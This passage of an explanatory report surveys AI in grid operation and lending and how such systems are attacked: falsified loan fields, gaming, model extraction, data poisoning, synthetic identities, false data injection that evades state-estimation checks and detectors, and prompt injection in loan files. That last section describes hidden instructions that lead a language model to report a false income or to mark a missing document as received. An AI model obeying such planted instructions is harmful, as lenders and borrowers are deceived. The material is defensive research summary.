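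A South Korean team built one of the winning agents in 2020. In *Winning the L2RPN Challenge* (2021), Yoon, Hong and colleagues explained that the agent intervened only when a line came close to its limit. It then chose a target layout for the grid and worked out the switching needed to reach it. Judging layouts rather than individual switching actions simplified the learning, because different sequences of actions can lead to the same layout. The agent avoided blackouts in every test scenario. Later in 2020, RTE made one contest harder by adding an opponent that disconnected lines, and a team from the Chinese company Baidu won it.

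These results show that software can find useful switching actions on a simulated grid much smaller than France's. They don't show how often the software would fail on a real grid, where measurements can be wrong and a switch may jam. RTE has not publicly reported letting such an agent operate its network.

China has come closer to live use. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation and Control* (Diao et al., 2020) describes a prototype in a control centre in Jiangsu province. The prototype exchanged data with the operators' grid-management software every five minutes. It took less than a second to propose ways to keep voltages within limits and reduce losses. The published tests used snapshots of the real grid. This is stronger evidence than a competition, but it doesn't show that the agent controlled equipment without approval.

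China's government has since set a target of having at least five specialised AI models widely used across its energy industries by 2027. The target covers coal, oil and gas as well as electricity grids, but doesn't specify how much the models should decide.

### Batteries and flexible demand

Software already controls some distributed energy resources on its own. These are the small generators, batteries and controllable loads connected to local networks. It also runs some much larger batteries. At the Hornsdale battery in South Australia, Tesla's Autobidder software forecasts prices, submits offers to the electricity market and directs charging and discharging. Nobody checks the forecast before the software acts on it, so a bad one directly costs the owner money. Suppose a battery buys 100 megawatt-hours at $20 each and loses 15 in storage. Selling the remaining 85 at $80 each makes $4,800,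 but selling them at $20 each loses $300.

In Britain, the supplier Octopus Energy uses software called Kraken to choose when some customers' electric cars charge. Customers set when they need the car, and the software picks the cheaper hours before then. A mistake with one car matters little to the grid, since a home charger draws only about 7 kilowatts. But if the same mistake started 100,000 chargers at once, demand would jump by 700 megawatts, about the output of a large power station. It's hard to tell from outside how much of Kraken is AI and how much is conventional optimisation, but it acts on its predictions without anyone approving each decision.

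Data centres could become another flexible load. Emerald AI, a US company, makes software that slows or pauses computing jobs, or moves them elsewhere, when a utility needs to reduce demand. Utility Dive reported that in a UK test the software reduced a computing load by more than a third in under a minute. In Oregon, it cut a data centre's power use by 20% in simulated weather emergencies.

In these arrangements, the utility decides when it needs a reduction and the software works out how to deliver it. The two sides agree in advance how large, long and frequent the reductions can be, and the data centre sets minimum levels that protect critical work. Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility preparing its own pilot, also wants to be able to disconnect the data centre itself, a control its chief operating officer called "non-negotiable". EPRI's Anuja Ratnayake warned that sudden disconnection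 could damage sensitive computing hardware, and that instantly losing a gigawatt-scale data centre would also cause problems on the grid.

### Emergency control

In the fastest uses of AI, a person has no time to consider its advice. After a short circuit on a hot day, the motors in many air conditioners can stall. Stalled motors draw a large current, which keeps the voltage low and may cause more equipment to disconnect. Protective relays can stop this by cutting off some customers, but a relay with fixed settings might disconnect 10% of local demand whenever the voltage stays below a threshold for half a second, even if 3% would have been enough or 20% was needed.

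HADREC, a research project led by PNNL, uses reinforcement learning to choose how much demand to disconnect and where. The training penalises both low voltage and unnecessary disconnections. The controller can cut a little, measure the result a fraction of a second later and cut more if the voltage has not recovered.

*Accelerated Derivative-Free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Grid Emergency Voltage Control* (2022), a paper by the project's researchers, reports tests of one such method on two standard simulated grids with 39 and 300 buses, the points where lines, generators and customers connect. The method learned faster than another common reinforcement-learning technique and worked well in conditions that were not part of its training. It also compared favourably with a method that repeatedly solves a model of the grid to find the best next action.

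Real grids are much larger. EPRI is designing its planning software to handle models with up to 150,000 buses. Engineers also can't cause thousands of faults on a live grid to train a controller, so it has to learn from a simulator. If the simulator assumes that 30% of air conditioners will stall and 60% do, the controller may disconnect too few customers at first. It might correct itself at the next reading, unless the voltage has already fallen far enough for other equipment to disconnect. The published results come from simulation, and no grid operator is publicly known to have put HADREC in charge of disconnecting customers.

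## How can an AI lending system be manipulated?

A lender gets much of its data from the applicant, who can therefore mislead the software without breaking into any system. Applicants can lie on the form or spend a month behaving like someone who repays loans. Other attackers corrupt the records used to train the model, or apply under an invented identity. The table lists the main methods.

| Route | What the attacker must know | Evidence | Main defence |
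|---|---|---|---|
| Input manipulation | Which fields count, and ideally the model's scores | Lies are an old problem; computed attacks come from tests | Verify the fields; train on attacked examples |
| Gaming by honest applicants | Roughly what the lender rewards | Real digital lenders and a field experiment | Rely less on behaviour that is cheap to change |
| Model extraction | Little at first, but it takes many answers | Theory and experiments | Limit the number and precision of answers |
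| Data poisoning | Which records the lender will train on | Faulty records are real; deliberate poisoning comes from experiments | Check data before retraining |
| False identities and documents | What proof the lender accepts | Real lending | Get the facts from their source |
| Prompt injection | That a language model reads the file | Mostly settings other than lending | Restrict what the model can output and do |

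### Changing a few fields

An applicant whose true chance of default is 20% has a total of about −1.4 in the logistic regression described earlier, so a lender with a 16.7% cutoff refuses the loan. Suppose the applicant overstates their income, which lowers the total by 0.2, understates their rent (0.15) and gives a more favourable purpose for the loan (0.05). The total falls to −1.8, the estimated chance of default falls to 14%, and the software approves the loan. The lender expects to make $192 on a $10,000 loan, but the borrower is no more likely to repay than before, so the true expectation is a loss of $240.

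An attacker who knows the model's weights can work out which false information on a loan application would help most. For a neural network, the attacker can use the gradient, which shows how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. Researchers developed many of these attacks on image-recognition software, where tiny changes to thousands of pixels can alter the model's answer while the picture looks the same to a person.

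An attacker has less freedom to alter a table of applicant data than an image. Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy name three obstacles in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*: some fields are categories, some can't be changed, and some depend on each other. An applicant either owns a home or doesn't, and can't undo last year's missed payment. An applicant who claims a lower ratio of debt to income must also report debts and an income that match it. The lender also verifies some fields with an employer or a credit bureau. But once a false income has passed those checks, a person reading the file is no more likely to notice it than to spot an altered pixel in an image.

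*Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems*, a 2020 paper by Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, examined a system that the Luxembourg bank BGL BNP Paribas used to decide whether customers could overdraw their accounts. The system had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. Its model was a random forest, which combined the outputs of 500 decision trees. It approved requests by itself and sent refusals to staff, who could overrule it. Anyone who fooled it into approving a request would therefore have the money before a person looked at the request.

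Each request had 46 fields, and the researchers judged that an attacker could change 16 of them. An existing attack on decision trees changed the model's answer in 75% of cases, but every altered request broke at least one of the bank's rules about valid data. The researchers then wrote a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection. In each of 10,000 rounds, it took 40 altered versions of a request, discarded the worse half, and combined and randomly changed the rest to replace the discarded ones. It favoured versions that obeyed the rules, won approval, asked for a large sum and stayed close to the original.

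The search started from 4,000 requests that the system had rightly refused. For 338 of them (8.45%), it found a valid version that the model would approve for more than 1,000 units of currency. The researchers then retrained the model on examples of the attack and ran the search on 4,000 new requests, but it found no valid attack.

The 8.45% figure measures the model's weakness rather than a thief's chances, because the search required the model's estimated probability for each version it tried, which a bank doesn't give customers, and it tried hundreds of thousands of versions of each request. The successful defence was also tested only against the attack used in its training. In a later doctoral thesis, Simonetto compared defences across more than 200 models, five datasets and 14 training methods, and returned to BGL BNP Paribas for a real case.

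### Training a model on attacks

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues, September 2026) mainly examines whether such a defence works against an unfamiliar attack. The researchers used 396,030 loans from Lending Club, a US company that began as a peer-to-peer platform, where individual investors funded other people's loans. They trained three models to separate repaid loans from those written off: a logistic regression, a neural network, and a transformer (the design behind language models) adapted to tables.

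The researchers let their attacks change only fields that they thought an applicant could manipulate. These were income, the ratio of debt to income, the balance on credit cards and similar accounts, the share of available credit in use, the loan's purpose and the postcode. They ran four attacks:

- The fast gradient sign method moves each permitted numerical field once, by a tenth of its range, in the direction that makes the applicant look safer.
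- Projected gradient descent stays within the same limit but takes 40 small steps, recalculating the direction each time.
- DeepFool looks for the smallest change that moves the applicant across the line between refusal and approval.
- Salt-and-pepper noise sets some fields to their highest or lowest value at random, and so imitates crude tampering or bad data.

The noise attack requires no knowledge of the model. The other three attacks use the model's gradients, so they require an attacker who is an insider or has a good copy of the model.

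Before any attack, the undefended logistic regression identified 76% of the borrowers who went on to default. That fell to 65% under either the one-step or the 40-step attack and to 56% under DeepFool. The transformer's rate fell from 76% to 51% under DeepFool in one set of runs and to 60% in another.

The researchers built the defence by adding one attacked application to the training data for every four ordinary ones and labelling the attacked ones with their true outcomes. The table shows how well the transformer then ranked borrowers. Each figure is the chance that it scored a randomly chosen borrower who repaid above a randomly chosen one who defaulted, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

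| Trained on | Unaltered data | One-step attack | DeepFool | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| One-step attack | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| Noise | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
| All four attacks | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on the one-step attack also protected the model against the 40-step version, which uses gradients in much the same way. It helped somewhat against DeepFool but not against noise. Training on noise did not protect against the gradient attacks. Training on the mixture gave the most even protection and barely reduced performance on unaltered data.

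The 0.980 figure looks too good, since the model ranked attacked applications better than honest ones. Niewzwaag and colleagues explain that the attack shifts the defaulters' fields by a fixed amount, which a model learns to recognise if it has seen the attack in training. A real fraudster has no reason to make the same shift. The smaller gains against DeepFool, which makes no fixed shift, are probably a better measure of how much the training helps.

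The researchers repeated the experiments on a smaller set of loans from Prosper, another US platform, where the models were weaker even before the attacks and the attacks did more damage. The neural network's figure fell from 0.698 to 0.588 under the one-step attack and to 0.545 under DeepFool, which is close to guessing. Protection again transferred well between gradient attacks, but hardly at all between those and noise. The 0.90 reached on the larger set is unusually high for consumer loans, so the Prosper results may be closer to what most lenders would see.

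The tests also made some attacks easier than they would be in practice. A lender normally gets card balances from a credit bureau, so an applicant can't type in a lower one. Changing a field by a tenth of its range can also require a very large lie. The median income in the Lending Club data was $64,000 but the highest was $8.7 million, so a tenth of the range could exceed a typical applicant's income, depending on which extreme values the researchers removed. They acknowledge that their attacks don't fully reflect what real borrowers could do or what lenders verify.

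Unlike adversarial training, verification doesn't depend on how the attacker chose the false figure. For example, the lender can compare the stated income with deposits in the applicant's bank account.

### Applicants who learn the rules

Some applicants change their data without lying, for example by keeping borrowed money in an account for a month. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues call this gaming in *Strategic Classification* (2015). It breaks no rule, but it gives the applicant an advantage that the rule's designer didn't intend. Paying off a credit card before applying is different, because it may make the borrower safer to lend to.

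Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game with two moves. The lender publishes a rule *f* that answers +1 (accept) or −1 (refuse). An applicant with true data *x* can then change it to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance is worth 2 more than refusal, so a refused applicant makes the change only if some acceptable *y* costs less than 2. If Δ(*x*) is the data after any such change and *h*(*x*) is the right answer for the original data, the lender chooses *f* to maximise

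Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

The best approval rule accounts for gaming. Suppose people with at least $1,000 in savings usually repay, each $100 of apparent savings costs an applicant $10 to arrange, and approval is worth $50 to them. Applicants will then add up to $500 in apparent savings. A lender that requires $1,000 will approve people who have little more than $500. If it requires $1,500, only the people it wants, those with more than $1,000, will find it worthwhile to make up the difference.

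Under the higher threshold, an applicant with $1,200 now has to spend $30 to look as if they have $1,500, and one who doesn't know the trick is refused. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) makes a similar but more general criticism of the standard model: it has stable solutions only if every applicant is perfectly strategic, and its best rules can greatly harm others when people behave differently.

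Finding the best rule can also be very hard. Hardt and colleagues gave an efficient method for cases like the savings example, in which the cost depends on separate values for the starting point and the destination. They also proved that, for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this to the more modest goal of finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve. No fast method can always find such a rule, assuming that two classes of problems are different, as computer scientists believe. These results concern worst cases, so a lender with a few well-understood fields may still find a good rule.

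### The Kenyan experiment

The theory assumes that people respond sensibly to a rule. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested this in Nairobi, where lenders already offered small loans through phone apps that score people on how they use their phones. They installed an app that imitated these products on the phones of 1,557 volunteers. It recorded such things as the number of calls and texts, but not their content. Financial regulations prevented them from making actual loans, so the app paid cash rewards of up to 1,000 shillings a week, or about $10.

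First, the researchers measured how easily people change each habit. In some weeks they offered a randomly chosen payment for one action, such as 3 shillings for each text sent. In their model, someone who gets *β* for each action does *β*/*c* more of them, where *c* measures how hard the habit is to change. The values of *c* in the 2026 online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* imply that a payment of one US cent per action would lead to about 29 extra texts a week but only two extra calls.

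The researchers then built two kinds of rule to guess a person's income from three phone habits. The ordinary rule used the habits that best predicted income when nobody had a reason to change them. It added money for outgoing calls and took off 0.4 cents for each text sent, since high earners sent fewer. The robust rule accounted for how hard each habit was to change, and cut the deduction for texts to about 0.1 cents. They then offered people money for being classified as high earners. Some participants saw the exact formula, with sliders for trying different numbers of calls and texts, while others knew only the goal.

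Participants who didn't see the formula often guessed wrong about what it rewarded. On average they made fewer calls and sent more texts, the opposite of what it rewarded, although the estimates were very noisy. Participants who saw the formula changed their behavior in the direction it rewarded. This raised the typical error of the ordinary income rule from $3.24 to $3.87 a week, and that of the robust rule from $3.23 to $3.66. The average payment was a little over $3.

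The researchers also tested rules that predicted intelligence and overall phone activity. The revised analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025) found that, across all the rules tested, disclosure made the ordinary ones 23% worse and the robust ones 9.3% worse. The uncertainty is large, roughly 12 percentage points either way for the first figure and 8 for the second. A 2023 version of the paper put the figures at 17% and 6%.

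So secrecy helped, at least for a week, and a lender that expects gaming loses less by publishing its rule. It is less clear how far these results apply to lending. The three phone habits explained only about 2% of the differences in income between participants, and the income test with a disclosed formula covered only 165 weeks of individual behaviour. Borrowers who apply repeatedly also have longer to learn and can share what they find. Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy isn't a robust defence, because information leaks and outsiders can often infer the rule from its results.

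There is evidence of manipulation in real lending. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), the earlier version, reports that as phone-based lenders grew, borrowers learned which behaviour would raise their credit limits, and that several lenders restricted lending after being manipulated. It also cites a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was among the top five reasons people gave for saving money in digital accounts. Saving may have made some of them safer borrowers, so a lender can't treat every response to its rule as an attack.

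Lenders usually respond to manipulation by keeping the rule secret and retraining the model when it stops working. They then have to learn from bad loans, which can take a year or more to appear. The Kenyan method is designed to predict the gaming beforehand, but few lenders could run a 1,557-person experiment. A cheaper option is to ask people how they would respond to hypothetical payments. In the 2026 appendix, Björkegren and colleagues estimated that a disclosed income rule built from such answers would have a typical error of $3.64, compared with $3.59 for one built from the experiment and $3.88 for an ordinary rule.

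Gaming also favours some applicants over others. In the 2020 analysis, people at the 90th percentile found it 2.5 times easier to change their behaviour than people at the 10th. A lender whose model is easy to game may reward skill with phones instead of the ability to repay.

### Copying a model from its explanations

In the United States, lenders send refused applicants an adverse action notice stating the reasons for the refusal. Such explanations help people correct errors and improve their chances, but each one also reveals a little about the model, which makes model extraction easier.

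How many answers this takes depends on their precision. A logistic regression with ten inputs has 11 unknown numbers: a weight *w* for each input and a constant *b*. If the lender discloses the exact estimate *p*, each application gives one equation,

ln(1/*p* − 1) = −(*b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₁₀*x*₁₀)

and 11 sufficiently different applications are enough to solve for everything. A bare yes or no contains far less information, and a model made of hundreds of trees has far more to learn.

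A counterfactual explanation can disclose even more. It describes a change that would have turned the refusal into an approval, such as a lower card balance. If the model is a logistic regression and the lender gives the smallest such change across all the inputs at once, the change in each input is proportional to its weight. A change of 0.2 in one input and 0.1 in another would mean the first has twice the weight of the second.

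A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what changes would get the loan approved, which is very close to what an attacker wants to know. *PermuteAttack* (2020), a method for explaining and testing machine-learning credit scorecards, draws on research into attacks on AI to produce these explanations. The easiest honest way to qualify can involve the same change as the easiest lie. For example, if a lower credit card balance would get the loan approved, an applicant could either pay down the card or falsify the balance.

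An attacker with a copy of the bank's model could run a search like Ghamizi and colleagues' on the copy, without sending the bank so many trial applications that it would notice. The best application found this way might still fail at the bank, because the copy is likely to be wrong about some applicants close to the cutoff, where small differences matter most.

Real notices are harder to exploit than these examples. They typically give a few reasons in words, such as "balances too high", without weights. Each application also needs an identity and leaves a record. Lenders can limit how often one person or device asks for a quote, and can round any scores they disclose. Verifying inputs also helps, since an applicant who can't fake their income gains little from knowing that it matters. Publicly documented cases of copying a lender's model from its refusals are hard to find, although a successful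 copier would have reason to keep quiet.

### Corrupting what the model learns from

In data poisoning, the attacker alters the past cases that the lender will use to build its next model, so that people like them appear to be safe borrowers. The attacker doesn't need to change their own application.

Suppose 400 of 2,000 past borrowers who share some characteristic defaulted. The model learns that the group has a 20% default rate, and the lender refuses its members. If a fraud ring takes out 500 small loans through borrowers with the same characteristic and repays them all, the rate falls to 400 in 2,500, or 16%, just below the lender's cutoff. This is slow and expensive, because the ring has to find 500 plausible borrowers and wait for the lender to retrain the model. In a group of only 20 past borrowers with four defaults, five repaid loans would have the same effect. A model that ignores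 patterns found in very few people is harder to manipulate this way, but it may also overlook honest applicants with unusual circumstances.

A lending system can also be manipulated through credit-bureau records, which many lenders use both to assess applicants and to train models. These records can become wrong through a break-in, dishonest or careless reporting by a company, or a false complaint that leads the bureau to delete an accurate entry. At first, the error is input manipulation and helps one person. If it is still there when a lender next builds a model, it becomes part of the training data.

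If an attacker deletes a fifth of the defaults from the records of a group whose real default rate is 20%, the lender's model will estimate the rate at 16%. The lender will then start approving everyone in the group, including people whose own records are accurate. Several lenders that buy data from the same bureau could make the same mistake, whereas a lie on an application form affects only the lender that receives it.

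The missing credit limits described earlier show that bad bureau data is a problem, but they were a reporting error, not an attack. Deliberate poisoning of a credit model seems to be known only from research. Poisoning is harder at banks that don't let a model keep learning after deployment, like those in the ECB's workshops, because staff can check the data for sudden changes before they train a new version. They can also keep a set of older, well-checked loans and compare how the old and new models score them. A large, unexplained improvement in one small group's scores would be a reason to investigate.

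### People who don't exist

A synthetic identity combines real and invented details, such as a genuine identification number with a false name and date of birth. The fraudster may use it for months or years to build a good credit history, then borrow as much as possible and disappear. The lending model may have worked as intended, because everything in the record was consistent with a reliable borrower.

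The attacker needs to know how the lender checks identity, but hardly anything about its scoring model. This kind of fraud, like forging payslips, is an established problem in lending and doesn't depend on AI, but generative AI makes the supporting evidence easier to produce. A forger once had to edit a payslip, a bank statement and an employer's letter separately and keep the figures consistent, whereas a model can produce the whole set with matching dates and amounts. A table of data is hard to attack because its values must be consistent with each other, and that consistency is now easier to fake when the attacker supplies all the documents.

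Loss figures can hide the size of synthetic identity fraud, in which a fraudster borrows under an invented identity. A victim of ordinary identity theft usually complains, but when the borrower is invented there may be nobody to complain, so the lender can easily record the unpaid loan as an ordinary default. If invented borrowers tend to have short credit histories, the next model trained on these records will overestimate the risk of short histories, and may refuse young people and recent immigrants as a result. The effect is like data poisoning, even if nobody intended to corrupt the model.

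Software that looks for signs of forgery in a document, such as mismatched fonts, will catch careless work, but forgers can test their documents on similar software and improve them. Instead of relying on the applicant's copy, a lender can more safely get transactions directly from the bank and earnings from the employer or tax authority, with permission. A forger would then have to deceive or break into those organisations too. The lender still needs to check that the records belong to the applicant, because someone could apply using another person's real account. People who are paid in cash or work informally may have no such records.

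### Instructions hidden in a loan file

Prompt injection requires even less knowledge of the lender. The attacker only has to guess that a language model will read the file.

The damage an injected instruction can do depends on the model's job. A model that writes summaries might leave out a missed payment. A model that extracts income from payslips might report $6,000 a month instead of $2,000, and the scoring model would then use the wrong figure. An AI agent with access to the lender's other software could do more, such as marking a missing document as received. At the ECB's banks, which kept generative AI out of credit scoring, an injected instruction could affect a loan only through supporting tasks like these.

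Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection many times against general-purpose assistants that read web pages and e-mails. Well-documented cases of someone using it to get a loan are hard to find, though a lender might not recognise one, since the file would just appear to contain a wrong number. Prompt injection is a plausible way to manipulate an AI lending system, but it is not yet proven in lending as forged documents are.

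Filters that search for suspicious text can help, as can converting each document to an image so that the model reads only what is visible. Neither stops every attack, because an attacker can word an instruction in many ways or put it in visible text. It is more dependable to strictly limit what the model reading the documents can do. It could fill in a form with a few fields, without access to other tools, while conventional software applies the lending rules.

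That would stop an injected "approve this loan" from having any effect, because the form has no field for it, but the false $6,000 would still be accepted as a valid entry in the income field. To catch it, the lender has to compare the number with something the applicant didn't write, such as deposits reported by the bank.

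## How can AI used in grid operation be manipulated?

Grid operators, unlike most lenders, can check their data against physical laws. These laws link the power flows on connected lines, so a single false reading is usually inconsistent with the readings around it. To mislead a control room, an attacker has to falsify several readings consistently or target data that can't be checked this way, such as a weather forecast. Nearly all the published evidence comes from simulations on standard test grids, so it shows what is possible but not how often an attack on a working grid would succeed.

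### False readings that fit together

In false data injection, an attacker falsifies some of the measurements used in state estimation, so that the software estimates the grid's condition incorrectly.

The main unknowns in state estimation are the voltage angles at the buses. A bus's angle measures how far its alternating voltage cycle is ahead of or behind that of a reference bus. Power flows from buses that are ahead to buses that are behind. In a simplified version of the equations, the flow on a line is proportional to the angle difference between its ends.

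If *x* is the list of unknown angles and *z* the list of meter readings, then

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

where *e* is the meters' errors and *H* is a table of numbers that describes how the lines connect and how easily each one carries power. There are normally more readings than unknowns, so no set of angles fits them all exactly. The software picks the estimate *x̂* that leaves the smallest squared errors, with more weight (*W*) on the more precise meters:

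*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

The software then calculates the residual, *z* − *Hx̂*, which is the gap between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If its length, ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖, is above a threshold, the software warns of bad data.

Suppose three buses form a triangle. A power station at bus 1 supplies customers at buses 2 and 3, and each line carries 20 megawatts for every degree of difference between its ends. Bus 1 is the reference, with an angle of zero, which leaves two unknown angles, *θ*₂ and *θ*₃. Ignoring errors, the three line meters should read

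*z*₁₂ = −20*θ*₂
*z*₁₃ = −20*θ*₃
*z*₂₃ = 20*θ*₂ − 20*θ*₃

If the true angles are −6 and −10 degrees, the lines carry 120, 200 and 80 megawatts. The readings on lines 1–2 and 2–3 should add up to the reading on line 1–3, apart from small errors. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2 megawatts, a threshold of 3.9 gives a false alarm for 5% of readings that have not been tampered with.

| Readings, in megawatts | Line 1–2 | Line 1–3 | Line 2–3 | Length of residual |
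|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 121 | 199 | 81 | 1.7 |
| One falsified | 121 | 139 | 81 | 36.4 |
| Two falsified to match | 121 | 139 | 21 | 1.7 |

The single false reading sets off the alarm, but the matching pair doesn't. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that this works on any grid that uses the simplified equations. If an attacker adds *Hc* to the readings, where *c* is any change in the angles, the estimate moves by exactly *c* and the residual stays the same:

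(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

In the triangle, *c* adds 3 degrees to *θ*₃, so *Hc* lowers the readings for lines 1–3 and 2–3 by 60 megawatts. The software then estimates that line 1–3 carries 140 megawatts. If the line's limit is 180 megawatts, the line is overloaded by 20 megawatts, but the estimate shows it 40 megawatts below the limit.

### What the attacker needs

Liu and colleagues found that, on a test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, an attacker could usually falsify readings from 10 meters to change one chosen angle by a chosen amount. The attacker had to know *H* and pick the right 10 meters.

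In a longer version of the paper, under the same title, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) described these as strong requirements. The layout of a grid changes with daily maintenance and unexpected breakdowns, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in substations protected against intruders. The simplified equations also become inaccurate on large grids, which may limit the effect of the attack. Experienced operators may also notice something is wrong.

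Operators can make the attack harder by protecting some of the meters. In the triangle, any hidden change affects at least two of the three readings. If the operator secures two meters, their readings determine both angles, so the attacker can't hide a change to the third. Kundur explains in the lecture slides *Cyber Security of the Smart Grid* that a hidden attack may not exist if the attacker controls too few meters. With *m* meters and *n* unknowns, a hidden attack always exists once the attacker controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters, which is two in the triangle and more than 800 on the 300-bus grid. Operators therefore don't need to secure every meter, but they do need to choose carefully which ones to secure, since 10 well-placed meters can be enough for an attacker.

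Independent sensors also help. Phasor measurement units use satellite time signals to measure voltage angles directly. One at bus 3 would show −10 degrees while the false readings implied −7. The attacker would also have to falsify that sensor or interfere with its time signal, which researchers have done in laboratory tests.

Operators can also change the network's settings so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date, an approach called moving target defence. Some equipment can alter how easily a line carries power. Suppose the operator adjusts line 2–3 to carry 25 megawatts per degree instead of 20. If an attacker who doesn't know this still takes 60 megawatts off both readings, the changes correspond to a shift of 2.4 degrees on line 2–3 and 3 degrees on the other line. That mismatch alone produces a residual of about 7 megawatts, well above the threshold. However, these adjustments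 can move power away from the cheapest routes.

### Deceiving a trained detector

False readings that pass the residual check may still look unusual. In the triangle, they lower the apparent demand at bus 3 from 280 megawatts to 160 and raise it at bus 2 from 40 to 100. A machine-learning detector trained on past readings could learn that such a shift is unlikely on a weekday afternoon.

The attacker's false data must also meet other physical constraints. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026), which tests attacks on a 118-bus grid, requires the false data to show zero net power at buses with no generators or customers. If bus 2 were only a junction, the extra 60 megawatts of demand there would reveal the attack.

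Attackers can also manipulate the inputs to detectors of false grid data. Much of the research assumes an attacker who knows everything about the detector. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) defends this assumption because it lets operators study the worst case. Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems*, an IEEE task force report, that even such an attacker can't easily adapt methods that deceive image-recognition software. When researchers applied one of these methods to one such detector, the older residual check caught the altered readings before the method fooled the detector often enough to be useful.

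Researchers then developed attacks that start from false data of the form *Hc* and adjust it to get past the detector too. These can work, but the adjustment tends to weaken the original attack. In the triangle, the attacker has to take at least 20 megawatts off the reading for line 1–3 to hide the overload. If the detector flags any change above 15 megawatts, the attacker can't hide the overload without being detected. Zografopoulos and colleagues report the same trade-off in existing studies, where attacks that evade the detector more often usually achieve less of their intended effect.

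An attacker may not need a map of the grid or access to its detectors. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (Islam, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) simulated an attacker who had neither, and who could see and change readings only at compromised sensors. The attacker used past readings from those sensors to learn roughly how power and voltage vary together. The researchers tested the attack on a 300-bus grid with a year of hourly demand data from PJM, against ten machine-learning detectors. On average, the false data escaped a detector 84% of the time and distorted the control centre's picture of where demand was by 22%. The attack scored 18.7% on a measure combining stealth and effect, compared with 5.6% for the best of seven earlier methods.

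Those averages cover four cases in which the attacker controlled 10%, 30%, 60% or all of the sensors, and few real intruders would control even 30%. If each hourly set of readings had an independent 16% chance of revealing the attack, a 12-hour attack would go undetected only about one time in eight. Detection in successive hours is probably not independent, though, because a detector that misses a pattern once may keep missing it. The study measured errors in the control centre's picture of the grid, not blackouts.

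*HKD-ACPA* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies false data that hides physical damage. The simulated attacker disconnects lines or changes their electrical properties, blocks measurements from the affected area, and falsifies up to nine readings around its edge by up to 25% each. A detector must then identify the lines that were tampered with. The attacker knows only the local part of the grid and some of the detector's past outputs.

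| Detector's errors | 30 buses, before false data | 30 buses, after | 118 buses, before false data | 118 buses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked lines it missed | 30% | 44% | 25% | 33% |
| Intact lines it wrongly flagged | 5% | 50% | 30% | 42% |

Before any data was falsified, the detector found every attacked line in only 26% of cases on the smaller grid and 41% on the larger. In those cases, the false data made it miss at least one attacked line 74% of the time on the smaller grid and 46% on the larger. Random changes to the readings did so about 25% of the time on both. Ren and colleagues suggest that operators encrypt or round the detector's confidence scores, authenticate the most influential sensors and check the detector's answers against power-flow equations.

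Training a detector on known attacks also helps, but a patient attacker can study the improved version. Zografopoulos and colleagues favour combining the votes of several different detectors, changing the detectors over time, and making small changes to the network's settings. False data designed to fool one detector often fails against another.

### False weather and false prices

Demand forecasts have no residual check, because tomorrow's temperature can't be measured yet. Their inputs also often come from outside the utility. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities of Load Forecasting Through Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Tan and Zhang (2019) trained three neural networks to forecast Switzerland's electricity demand, then altered the temperature data by up to 4°F (2.2°C). The average forecast error rose from about 1.6% to between 9% and 13%. The simulated attacker didn't know the models' parameters,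 and either built a substitute model from past data or queried the real one.

If a forecast is too high, the operator starts power stations it doesn't need. In the simulation, large errors of this kind added roughly $300,000 to $350,000 on some days, equivalent to four or five hours' normal operating costs. A forecast that is too low can be worse. Over ten simulated weeks, low forecasts left the operator with too little generation, forcing it to disconnect some customers on 27% to 31% of days. On more than 85% of days, the scheduled stations couldn't raise or lower their output fast enough to follow demand.

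These figures probably overstate the danger to a real grid. The simulation had only seven generators, kept a reserve of 3% and fixed a day ahead which stations would run. Real operators update their forecasts during the day and can start more stations if demand runs high. They can also compare several weather services, and a forecast 4°F away from all the others would stand out.

Forecasts also matter after a blackout, when operators need to know how much power each neighbourhood will draw before they reconnect it. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes how false forecasts could disrupt reconnection. It adds that utilities increasingly run forecasting models on cloud services, where an attacker may be able to query a model and learn how it behaves without breaking into the utility's network.

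In *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, Kortmann and Cramer (2026) simulated factories that shift production to hours when electricity is forecast to be cheap. They trained a neural network on German day-ahead prices, then altered its inputs, which were the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar power. One attack aimed to invert the forecast price curve so that a factory would buy electricity in the most expensive hours. When the changes were small enough to be hard for a person to notice, the factories kept about 90% of what they gained from shifting production.

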